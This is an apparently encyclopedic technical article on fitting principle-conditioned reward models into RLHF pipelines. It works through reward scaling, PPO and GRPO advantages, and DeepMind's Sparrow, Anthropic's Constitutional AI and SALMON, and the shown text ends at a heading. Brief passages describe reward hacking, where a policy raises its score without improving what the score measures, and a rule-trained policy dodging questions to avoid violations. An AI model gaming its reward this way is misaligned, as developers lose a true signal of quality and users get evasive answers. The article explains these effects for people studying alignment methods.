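# Using principle-conditioned reward models in existing RLHF pipelines

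## How RLHF uses a reward model, and what changes when the model is given a principle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The policy then generates new answers, called rollouts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

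A standard reward model takes in only the prompt and the answer. Its criteria for a good answer are fixed in its weights, so a developer who wants it to favour shorter answers, or fewer refusals, has to gather new comparisons and retrain it, which gets expensive. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat used 1,418,091 preference annotations. A principle-conditioned reward model also takes in a principle, which is a statement in ordinary language of what a good answer should or should not do. Editing the principle changes the scores. Since 2022 developers have put such models into existing RLHF pipelines, sometimes beside the standard reward model and sometimes in its place. Replacing the standard model isn't trivial, even though both kinds output a number, because developers tuned the rest of the pipeline to the old model's numbers.

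### Training a standard reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the classic RLHF pipeline. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. OpenAI trained a reward model of six billion parameters on these pairs. The reward model is a language model whose final layer, which normally predicts words, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

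The training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. The model assumes that

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all the pairs:

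loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

A gap of 0 between the two scores means an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Scoring every answer about cooking five points too high, for example, wouldn't change the loss. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary until somebody sets it. OpenAI set it before reinforcement learning began, by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

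In a Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A score of "7 out of 10" from a model that writes its verdicts has no such unit, so the difference between 6 and 7 isn't guaranteed to mean the same as a difference of 1 in a Bradley–Terry model.

The scores are also a rough proxy for human preferences. OpenAI trained reward models on comparisons from four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, so there was little more to learn from these labels. Still, a policy optimized hard enough against such a proxy will learn to produce answers that the reward model scores incorrectly. Raising the score without improving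 what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and the usual way to limit it is to penalize the policy for drifting from the model it started as.

### One training step

The penalty compares the policy with a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective is to maximise, on average over prompts and rollouts,

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

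where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities have come apart. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. In practice the code estimates the divergence token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), as the log-probability the policy gave the token minus the log-probability the reference model gave it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual bookkeeping: the reward model's score arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty falls on every token along the way.

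Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores every finished answer. Some prompts tend to get higher scores than others, so the algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score, an estimate of the policy's expected score on that prompt. The result is called the advantage. The update then changes the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

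The two algorithms that matter most for this subject differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the one OpenAI used, trains a value model alongside the policy. At each token t the value model predicts V(t), the reward still to come. With r(t) for the reward at that token (the KL penalty, plus the score if the token is the last), the prediction error is

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t),

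and the advantage is a fading sum of this error and the later ones,

A(t) = δ(t) + λ·δ(t+1) + λ²·δ(t+2) + …

with λ commonly at 0.95 for language models. At λ = 1 the sum collapses into something simpler: the reward that actually followed, minus the reward the value model predicted.

A value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn a prediction for every token from a score that arrives only at the last. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave both as reasons for dropping it. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and lets them serve as one another's baseline. For answer i,

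A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores,

and every token in the answer gets this same advantage. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers per question and set β to 0.04. Training raised their seven-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. They also found that the model gave right answers more consistently, but that the share of problems it could solve at least once in many attempts did not grow. That fits how the step works, since a reward model can only promote answers that the policy already produces.

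Both algorithms also limit the size of an update by clipping. Once an update has made a good token more likely than it was at sampling time by some margin, often 20%, making it even more likely doesn't improve the objective. The same applies to making bad tokens less likely. Lambert notes that many language-model runs take only one update per batch. In those runs, the policy being updated is still the one that wrote the answers, so clipping has no effect and the KL penalty is the main limit on how far the policy moves.

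PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO computes advantages from the unpenalized reward and then adds the penalty to the loss. This difference determines what happens when someone switches to a reward model with a different scale.

### From r(x, y) to r(x, y, P)

A principle-conditioned reward model changes one function signature. In place of r(x, y) the training loop calls r(x, y, P), where P is the principle; in SALMON, for example, the judging principles simply follow the prompt and the response in the reward model's input. A model of this kind can learn from the same Bradley–Terry loss, with P added to both terms:

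loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺, P) − r(x, y⁻, P) ).

The training pairs have to be such that the winner depends on P, or the model could ignore the text and lose nothing.

A principle-conditioned reward model is given the principle when it scores an answer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, used written principles at an earlier stage. A language model consulted them to decide which of two answers was better, and a standard reward model then learned from those decisions. That reward model was not given the principles when scoring, a difference Sun and colleagues stress in setting their own method apart. To change a rule in Constitutional AI, a developer has to relabel the data and retrain the reward model.

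P may be one text for all prompts or a text written for a single prompt. It may also be a rubric, a list of criteria that a model scores one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward in that case as a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … ,

where each c is a criterion, s the score on it and w its weight. For methods that produce a single number this way, they then put that number into the same KL-penalised objective as before.

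Two practical consequences follow from the new argument. In GRPO all the answers in a group need the same P, since otherwise the group mean averages marks given under different standards. PPO has a related difficulty with its value model. If P varies between training steps and the value model sees only the prompt and the answer, the best it can do is predict an average over principles, and the difference between a lenient principle and a strict one then turns up as advantage that the answer did nothing to earn. (Nor does the policy normally see P. Editing the text steers the reward model at once, but the policy only through further training.)

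### Scores from a number and scores from a text

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes two main reward model architectures, and principle-conditioned models come in both. A scalar reward model, like OpenAI's, outputs a number and needs one pass through the network per answer. A generative reward model writes a judgement in words, such as "The score of this response is 3 out of 5", and the training code has to extract the number. It can reason about the principle before giving a score, and a developer can read why an answer lost. However, it needs a pass through the network for every token it writes, and answers often tie because the scale has only a few whole numbers. Wu also describes hybrids with two outputs, one for a number and one for a critique.

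A generative reward model also complicates PPO. OpenAI started its value model from the weights of its reward model, which already produced a number from a prompt and an answer. It kept the reward model at six billion parameters partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable, which made the larger model a worse starting point for the value model. A generative reward model has no numerical output to reuse, so the value model has to start from something else. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value model. This may partly explain why nine of the 19 methods in Shan and Shao's overview table use GRPO or an extension of it, while four use PPO or an extension of it.

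Scoring methods also differ in how many answers the reward model evaluates at once. Pointwise scoring judges each answer alone, pairwise scoring compares two answers, and listwise scoring puts the whole group into one call. For a GRPO group of 64 answers, pointwise scoring takes 64 calls, pairwise scoring takes 2,016 if every pair is compared once, and listwise scoring takes one very long call. Pointwise scores go straight into the advantage formula, but pairwise results must first be converted into a number for each answer, such as the share of comparisons it wins.

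### What a change of scale does

Suppose a reward model gives four answers to one prompt the scores 2, 4, 4 and 5. The mean is 3.75 and the standard deviation 1.09, so the GRPO advantages are −1.61, 0.23, 0.23 and 1.15. Training makes the first answer less likely, the middle two slightly more likely, and the last more likely still. The table shows the same calculation for three other reward models that rank the answers in the same order.

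| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4, 5 | 3.75 | 1.09 | −1.61, 0.23, 0.23, 1.15 |
| 5, 7, 7, 8 (3 added) | 6.75 | 1.09 | −1.61, 0.23, 0.23, 1.15 |
| 20, 40, 40, 50 (multiplied by 10) | 37.5 | 10.90 | −1.61, 0.23, 0.23, 1.15 |
| 2, 4, 4, 9 (top score stretched) | 4.75 | 2.59 | −1.06, −0.29, −0.29, 1.64 |

Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect GRPO, because the mean moves with it. Multiplying every score by a positive constant has almost no effect, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor. Lambert's sample code adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this would matter only for a reward model whose scores barely differ. Changing the relative gaps between scores does affect training. In the last row, the order is the same, but the wider gap at the top raises the mean above the scores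 of the two middle answers, so training now pushes them down instead of up.

Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies small differences when scores are close together, and a coarse written scale makes this worse. Scores of 4, 4, 4 and 5 give the top answer an advantage of 1.73, more than it got in the more varied group above, where it also won by one point. If that one point was noise in the judge's scoring, GRPO has amplified it. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, omits the division because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers do equally well. Without the division, though, multiplying the scores by 10 multiplies the advantages by 10, so the scale matters again.

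In PPO it can matter from the start. Take two answers to one prompt. The first scores 5, but the policy has drifted a long way to produce it, and its log-probability stands 20 above the reference model's. The second scores 4 and stands only 5 above. With β at 0.1 the penalties are 2 and 0.5, and the second answer comes out ahead, 3.5 to 3. Now multiply the scores by 10. The first answer wins by 48 to 39.5. Since

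10·r − β·KL = 10·( r − (β/10)·KL ),

the new scale has had the same effect as cutting β to a tenth. The developer would have to raise β to 1 to get the old balance back. This is why a new reward model may need retuning even if it agrees with the old one about every ranking.

Whether a given PPO pipeline behaves like this depends on its code. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source implementations standardise the reward, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, before they subtract the KL term. This removes the factor of 10. Standardising the advantages afterwards does not, because the score and penalty have already been combined and are scaled together. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) lists other differences between implementations, including an adaptive β that changes during training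 to hold the penalty near a target, which would offset some of the change. Researchers disagree about how much such adjustments help. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference to PPO training, and that only a penalty on KL divergence or on the policy's entropy kept it stable for long. Anyone replacing a reward model needs to know which of these steps their code performs. Lambert observes that KL penalties have become less common since training on automatically checkable answers took off, and a run without one has no balance between reward and penalty to upset.

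### Replacing, adding and routing

A developer with a working pipeline can replace its reward model with a principle-conditioned one, so that r(x, y, P) becomes the whole reward. As described above, GRPO normalizes away the new reward's scale, but PPO may need a new β.

The developer can instead keep the standard model and add a second score to it:

R = r(x, y) + w · r(x, y, P).

Adding the two scores seems cautious because it keeps whatever the standard model learned from human comparisons, but normalisation then acts on the sum and no longer protects against a bad choice of units. Say the standard model gives four answers 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, while the principle-conditioned model gives them 2, 4, 4 and 5. If the principle-conditioned scores are given a weight of w = 1, the totals are 2.9, 4.2, 4.1 and 5, and the first answer ranks last. With w = 0.1, the totals are 1.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5,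 and the same answer ranks first, although neither model's scores have changed. The weight w determines which model's ranking prevails when the two differ, and its effect depends on how widely each model's scores are spread, which can shift as the policy improves or as someone edits P.

Routing sends different prompts to different scorers. For example, mathematics might go to an answer checker, open-ended requests to a principle-conditioned model, and the rest to the standard reward model. Each answer gets only one score, so there is no w to choose. GRPO suits this arrangement because it normalises within each group, and all the answers in a group share one prompt and therefore one scorer. PPO code that standardises over the whole batch does worse. If half the prompts get scores around 0 and the other half get marks out of 10, the batch mean falls between them, and the answers scored around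 0 start out below average whatever their quality. The value model receives the prompt and can learn to expect the difference, but until it does, the difference in scale distorts the policy's updates.

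## 2022: a rule model added beside the preference model

In September 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and support its answers with what it found. DeepMind built it on Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model. The announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), calls Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept". Sparrow's training pipeline had a standard reward model, called the preference model, and a separate rule model that received the text of a rule each time it scored a reply. Since these rules are principles, the rule model is an early principle-conditioned reward model.

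### One classifier for 23 rules

DeepMind's team wrote 23 rules after reading existing work on language harms and consulting experts. The rules included "don't make threatening statements" and "don't make hateful or insulting comments". Others dealt with risky advice or forbade Sparrow to pretend to be a person.

For the preference model, participants saw several answers to the same question and picked the one they liked most. For the rule model, each participant received a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. Labels about a single rule are easier to interpret, because a preference for answer A over answer B doesn't show whether the person objected to an insult in B, an error, or its length. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that the collection had more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations.

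The rule model was a language model given the rule and the dialogue in its prompt and fine-tuned to answer Yes or No to whether Sparrow had broken the rule. The training code used the probability of the answer as the score. Computing this score took one pass through the network, and because it was continuous, it avoided the ties that occur with ratings out of five.

A single classifier for all 23 rules could learn from all 14,000 conversations. Separate classifiers would have had only about 600 each if the data were divided evenly, and training on insults probably helps a model recognise harassment. The single classifier might not generalise to an edited or added rule, so anyone adding one would want some labelled conversations to test it on.

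### Adding the two scores

The preference score came from comparisons and had no natural range, while the rule score came from a probability. The team therefore normalised each by its own running mean and standard deviation, statistics that the training code updates as new scores come in. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the reward for a reply was, in outline,

R = (r_pref − μ_pref) / σ_pref + (r_rule − μ_rule) / σ_rule − programmatic penalties,

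where r_rule is the mean of the scores on the rules applied to that reply, counted so that higher means less likely to break them. Ordinary code computed the penalties, which covered length and malformed replies. Because the other two terms are in standard deviations, so in effect are the penalties: a penalty of 1 cancels a preference score one standard deviation above average.

The two means matter less than the standard deviations. They shift every reply's reward by the same amount, and a value model soon learns to predict a constant offset. Dividing by the standard deviations determines how much each model counts. The four answers from the previous section had preference scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and principle-conditioned scores of 2, 4, 4 and 5, and the first answer came first or last depending on the weight w. If these four answers were all the data behind the running statistics,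 the normalised totals would be 0.09, −0.05, −0.34 and 0.30. The fourth answer would win and the first would come second, and multiplying either model's scores by 10 would not change these totals.

Giving normalised rewards equal weights is still a choice, though. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, under idealised conditions, adding separately normalised rewards amounts to weighting each raw reward by its chosen weight divided by its standard deviation. A reward that hardly varies therefore gets a large weight.

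Dividing a rule score by its standard deviation makes the penalty for a violation grow as violations become rarer. Suppose a single rule gives a score of 1 when a reply follows it and 0 when it doesn't. If 20% of replies break the rule, the standard deviation is 0.4, and a violation lowers the reward by 1/0.4 = 2.5 units. At 8% the penalty is 3.7 units, and at 1% it is about 10. A developer may well want a large penalty for rare violations, but a false alarm by the classifier brings the same penalty, and late in training false alarms can make up a good share of what the classifier flags.

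Normalisation also doesn't remove correlation between the scores. People tend to dislike insults, so an insulting reply probably scores low on both preference and the rule, and the sum counts the insult twice. In tests on tool calling, where a model must write correctly formed requests to other software, Olaleye and colleagues estimated that such overlap would account for 34% of the variance of a sum of two normalised rewards, and 57% with four. Their correction removes the correlation before adding the rewards. It raised the training reward in their runs with three and four rewards, but didn't improve accuracy on new problems. In a mathematics experiment, where correctness and format were nearly the same signal, the correction gave format a negative weight and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, which seems worse than double counting.

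Later work moved the normalisation inside the GRPO group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a small example in which two answers can each earn up to one point for correctness and one for format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns a single point, adding the points and then normalising gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the other answer earns both points, so earning two points is reinforced no more strongly than earning one. Normalising each reward before adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. Training with this change gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model up to 6.3% higher accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, than ordinary GRPO.

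With a running standard deviation, the penalty for breaking a rule is about the same on every prompt at a given point in training, whereas with group statistics it depends on how the other answers to that prompt did. A rule that every answer in the group breaks equally then contributes nothing. Equal weights are also still used. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds normalised preference and rubric rewards with a weight of 1 on each, and reports that this worked consistently with two preference models and two image models. The main alternative has been to fit the weights to examples of good and bad answers, as Mu and colleagues did at OpenAI in 2024.

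### Five models in memory

The team trained Sparrow with synchronous advantage actor-critic (A2C), a 2016 algorithm. Like PPO, A2C uses a value model, but it makes only one update per batch and has no clipping. It is close to PPO run with a single update per batch, and the reward combination would work with PPO with little change.

Memory was a harder constraint. The loop needed the policy, the value model, the frozen reference model for the KL penalty, the preference model and the rule model. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, so five separate copies would need 700 gigabytes, not counting what the optimiser stores. DeepMind's team trained only the upper layers of each model and let all five share one frozen set of lower layers. If the shared layers make up four-fifths of the network, for example, the five models together take up the space of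 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 full models, or about 250 gigabytes. The saving depends on all five starting from the same base model, so a developer who adds somebody else's rule model to a pipeline needs enough memory for the whole model.

The classifier checks one rule per pass, so scoring a reply on all 23 rules would take 23 passes, compared with one for the preference model. The team instead scored each reply on a random subset of the rules and averaged the results. This takes less computation but adds noise, since a reply can go unpenalized when the rule it broke isn't in the subset. It also makes the value model's predictions less accurate, unless that model receives the sampled rules as input.

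### Choosing among finished replies

The two reward models had a second use after training. Sparrow generated several candidate replies and showed the user the one with the highest combined score. For this reranking step the team used a different formula,

score(y) = [ e^r / (e^r + e^m) ] · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n),

where r is the reply's preference score, m the average preference score over a large set of replies, and pᵢ the probability that the reply keeps rule i.

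The first factor equals σ(r − m), which in a Bradley–Terry model is the probability that a person would prefer this reply to one with an average score. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the formula needs no running statistics.

A geometric mean also penalizes a single clear violation much more than the arithmetic mean in the training reward does. Suppose one reply almost certainly keeps four rules, scoring 0.99 on each, and almost certainly breaks a fifth, scoring 0.01. A second reply is mildly doubtful on all five, scoring 0.75 on each. The first reply has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.79 to 0.75, but the lower geometric mean, 0.39 to 0.75. Multiplying by the preference factor limits how much a high preference score can make up for the violation. If the first reply scores two points above average on preference, its total is 0.88 × 0.39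 = 0.34, while the second reply, with an average preference score, gets 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.38.

Sparrow used both reranking and training. Reranking takes effect as soon as someone edits a rule, with no further training of the policy, but it requires extra generation and scoring on every turn. Training requires a lot of computation up front but adds none per reply.

### How well it worked

Participants who tried to make the finished system break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. According to DeepMind, the dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often before this training. The 8% reflects both the trained policy and the reranking, so it can't be credited to the combined training reward alone.

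The team's comparison of reward mixtures better shows whether the rule model was worth adding. A policy trained only on the preference score did well on preference but broke rules more often than one trained on both scores. A policy trained only on the rule score broke fewer rules but did worse on preference, since a policy can avoid most violations by deflecting the question. Training on both scores improved on the starting model in both respects. This is decent evidence that the preference model hadn't learned the rules from people's choices, at least with the data DeepMind had.

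Sparrow did not improve on some rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice. The team suspected that the search feature was the cause. Participants liked replies that cited evidence, so Sparrow tended to answer medical questions by repeating advice from web pages when it should have declined, and some of the pages it found contained stereotypes. If that is right, the preference score rewarded the same behaviour that the rule score penalised, and weighting the two equally was not enough to prevent it.

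Another limit of this kind of rule model is that it evaluates one conversation at a time. The team found that Sparrow could still show biases that appear only across many answers, such as being right more often about some groups of people than others. All of these figures describe a 2022 model and the people probing it then, so they are weak evidence of violation rates today.

### Constitutional AI put the principles in the labels

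Three months after Sparrow, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an attempt to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The researchers first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and fine-tuned on the rewrites. They then used the principles to produce training data for the reward model in the reinforcement learning stage.

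For each of 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers. A separate language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both answers and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and chose between the answers. One principle was to choose the less harmful answer, but to avoid answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The researchers recorded the probabilities the feedback model gave to the two answers and mixed these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They trained a preference model on the combined data, then used it in ordinary RLHF.

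The loss shows what happens to the principles on the way. If the feedback model gives answer A a probability p of being better, and Δ is the gap between the preference model's scores for A and B, then

loss = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ).

This is lowest when σ(Δ) = p. Suppose that one principle puts p at 0.9 for a certain kind of pair, another puts it at 0.3, and each is used half the time. The preference model isn't told which principle was used, so the best it can do is predict the average, 0.6. Bai and colleagues saw this averaging as an advantage, and found that drawing from 16 principles gave more robust scores than using one throughout. But the trained model can then predict only the average, not the 0.9 or 0.3 that a particular principle would give.

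The labels in Constitutional AI also affected the scale of the reward. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were usually near 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a limit of 40% to 60% helped more. A label of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the scores of two answers, while a label of 60% corresponds to a gap of only 0.4. Since the reinforcement learning settings stayed the same, the tighter limit probably acted much like a larger KL penalty on harmlessness. It would also have shrunk the gaps for harmlessness relative to those for helpfulness, whose labels came from people. The balance between the two depended on how many comparisons of each kind were in the data and how confident their labels were, whereas Sparrow's developers could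 adjust the balance between their two scores during training.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter models to be less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison is a little unfair to human feedback because the instructions to workers had changed. The workers who produced the older labels chose the more harmless answer, which was often evasive, whereas those who judged the final models were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. This change may explain part of the gap. It also illustrates the problem both companies were working on, since Anthropic had changed its mind about evasiveness but the old labels still reflected the earlier instructions.

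### What it takes to change a principle

Anthropic trained some policies for too long, and they became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and behaviour seemed to improve. Each edit still required relabelling and retraining, two steps that a rule model like Sparrow's doesn't need. *Constitutional AI* lists shorter iteration as one of its aims, and the method is faster to iterate on than human labelling because a model can relabel the data without any new human judgements.

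Anthropic's follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), applies the same method to personality traits. Adding a trait still includes generating pairs of answers, labelling them and training a preference model. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) takes an intermediate approach, using a separate preference model for each principle. A developer can then change a principle's weight without relabelling anything, but changing the principle itself requires new labels.

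| Where the principle sits | What a developer redoes after rewording it |
|---|---|
| In instructions to human labellers | Human comparisons, reward model, policy training |
| In the prompt of a labelling model (Constitutional AI) | Automatic comparisons, reward model, policy training |
| In one preference model per principle | Automatic comparisons and reward model for that principle, policy training |
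| In the reward model's input (Sparrow) | A check that the model understands the new wording, policy training |

A practical argument for labelling in advance is that it keeps slow judgements out of the training run. The feedback model made its 182,831 judgements once, beforehand. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used about 1.28 million prompts, so judging even one answer per prompt against a principle would have required about seven times as many judgements, and training would have had to wait for them. A preference model that has already learned the principles needs only one quick pass per answer. However, Mu and colleagues warn that some of the specified behaviour can be lost when developers distil rules into a reward model. Conditioning the reward model on the rules avoids this loss, provided that the model actually follows the text it is given. Sparrow's team used thousands of human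 judgements about specific rules to train that ability.

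## 2023: a reward model steered by written principles replaces the standard one

Sparrow used its rule model alongside a preference model. In October 2023, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, IBM and the University of Massachusetts Amherst introduced SALMON, which replaces the standard reward model with a principle-conditioned one as the only learned reward in an ordinary PPO loop. They used it to train a chatbot, Dromedary-2, from the 70-billion-parameter base version of Meta's LLaMA-2. The training took place in July and August 2023, according to the Self-Align team's *Dromedary-2 (verbose, v1) Model Card*.

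The SALMON researchers wanted an assistant that needed as little human labelling as possible. For supervised fine-tuning, the base model wrote its own example answers to about 150,000 prompts, guided by 17 rules and six worked examples. Another 14 principles guided the reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues count zero preference annotations for Dromedary-2, compared with 1.4 million for LLaMA-2-Chat, but their count excludes existing labels from other datasets. Before teaching the reward model to use principles, the team trained it on 160,000 human comparisons published by Anthropic and 160,000 comparisons from Stanford's SHP dataset.

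### Making the label depend on the principle

The new training data began with 9,800 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, then judged them against one principle at a time. The preference score was the log-probability of choosing answer A minus that of choosing answer B. Language models often favour an option because of its position, so the team ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. With ten principles, this comes to 98,000 scores and 196,000 passes through the network before reinforcement learning began.

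Unlike Constitutional AI, SALMON then gives the principles to the reward model as well. Each training example combines a prompt, its two answers and a random selection of principles, some of them negated. For instance, the "Concise" principle calls for an answer that deals with the task efficiently, while its negated version calls for one that avoids addressing the task directly. The answer that wins on the principle with the largest score difference becomes the preferred answer for the whole selection.

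Sun and colleagues illustrate the rule with the pair scored below. The last column shows their case, in which "Ethical" appears in its negative form. The column before it applies the same rule to the positive form.

| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | Lead, all positive | Lead, "Ethical" negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A by 1 | A by 1 |
| Ethical | 3 | 5 | B by 2 | A by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A by 1 | A by 1 |
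| Preferred answer | | | B | A |

The two answers are the same in both cases, but the label changes with the wording of the principles, so a reward model that ignored the principles couldn't fit both labels. Sun and colleagues also credit the negated principles with teaching the model to follow prohibitions, but they don't report a version trained without them.

If the team had added up the leads in the all-positive case, A and B would have tied, but the largest-difference rule selects B. The reward model therefore learns to judge each pair by its most decisive principle, even though its prompt describes a good response as one that meets all the criteria. A developer who adds a fourth principle to P shouldn't expect it to count for a quarter of the score, because it will decide the result alone on some pairs and hardly matter on others.

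### Fitting the model into PPO

SALMON's reward model outputs a scalar, so the value model can start from its weights, as OpenAI's did, and most of an existing PPO pipeline can be reused. Some later principle-following models, such as *RewardAnything* (2025), output written reasoning, scores and a ranking, which makes them less convenient to add to an existing pipeline.

The loop needed a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model. The team used QLoRA, which stores a frozen base model at about four bits per weight and trains only small add-on matrices. At that precision a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 gigabytes, so four full copies would need about 140 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues fitted all four models onto one GPU, presumably by keeping a single copy of the base and giving each model its own add-on. Sparrow's models had similarly saved memory by sharing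 their lower layers. The Self-Align team released the training code and Dromedary-2's weights. A separate, undocumented upload, zhiqings's *salmon-rm-70b-qlora-delta-v0*, holds the reward model's add-on weights.

Each PPO step used 576 rollouts. The KL coefficient β stayed at 0.02 and λ at 1, and the code normalised advantages over the whole batch. The best results usually came after 100 to 200 steps, or roughly 58,000 to 115,000 scored answers.

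### What drawing principles does to the objective

For each prompt, the team drew three of the 14 principles at random and put them in the reward model's input. The principles covered topics such as honesty, privacy, vivid language and careful handling of numbers. The team weighted the draw towards the principle on consistent reasoning for reasoning prompts and the one on ethics for red-teaming prompts, which people write to provoke harmful answers.

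The policy never sees the draw. Write D(P | x) for the probability of drawing the selection P for prompt x. Training then maximises, on average over prompts,

E[ r(x, y, P) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π(y | x) and P from D(P | x).

Since the policy writes y without knowing P, the two are independent once x is given. The expected reward of an answer is therefore

r̄(x, y) = Σ D(P | x) · r(x, y, P), summed over all selections P,

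and the policy is in effect training on r̄, a reward with no principle in it. There are 364 ways to choose three principles from 14, so computing r̄ exactly would take 364 passes per answer. A random draw takes one pass and gives the right value on average, with some noise.

How often a selection comes up is thus its weight in the reward. Suppose a red-teaming prompt has two likely answers, one that complies and one that declines. When the draw includes the ethics principle, declining scores 3 points higher, and when it doesn't, complying scores 1 point higher. Under a uniform draw the ethics principle comes up 3 times in 14, or 21% of the time, and the average lead for declining is

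0.21 × 3 − 0.79 × 1 ≈ −0.14,

so training favours compliance. The balance tips at 25%. If the team drew the ethics principle half the time, declining would lead by 1 point. In this example a developer could change what the policy learns without touching the reward model or any of the principles.

Sun and colleagues drew principles at random to make the reward model's preferences more diverse. That doesn't make the policy alternate between answers in the same proportions. The policy that maximises the objective is

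π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r̄(x, y) / β ),

and with β at 0.02, an average lead of 0.14 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by more than a thousand. A run of 100 to 200 steps won't get that far, but it pushes towards the answer that is best on average, whichever principles it fails.

Constitutional AI also ended up with a different kind of average over principles. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns when people or models label pairs of answers by a criterion that the reward model doesn't receive. The paper proves that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability of beating another answer. This ranking depends much more on how often an answer wins than on how much it wins by. The paper's example is a college admissions chatbot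 whose customers are mostly well off and slightly prefer not to see information about a grant for poorer students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and harms the minority a lot.

The same thing can happen with principles. Suppose one principle, used 60% of the time, favours answer A by 2 points, and another, used 40% of the time, favours answer B by 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 88% of comparisons with the first principle and less than 1% with the second, or 53% overall, so a reward model trained without the principles would put A ahead. For SALMON's policy, A's average lead is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, so B comes out ahead. SALMON's reward model learned from win-or-lose labels, so a large lead like the 5 points means that the judge was very predictable under that principle and shouldn't be taken as a measure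 of importance.

### Comparing answers under the same principle

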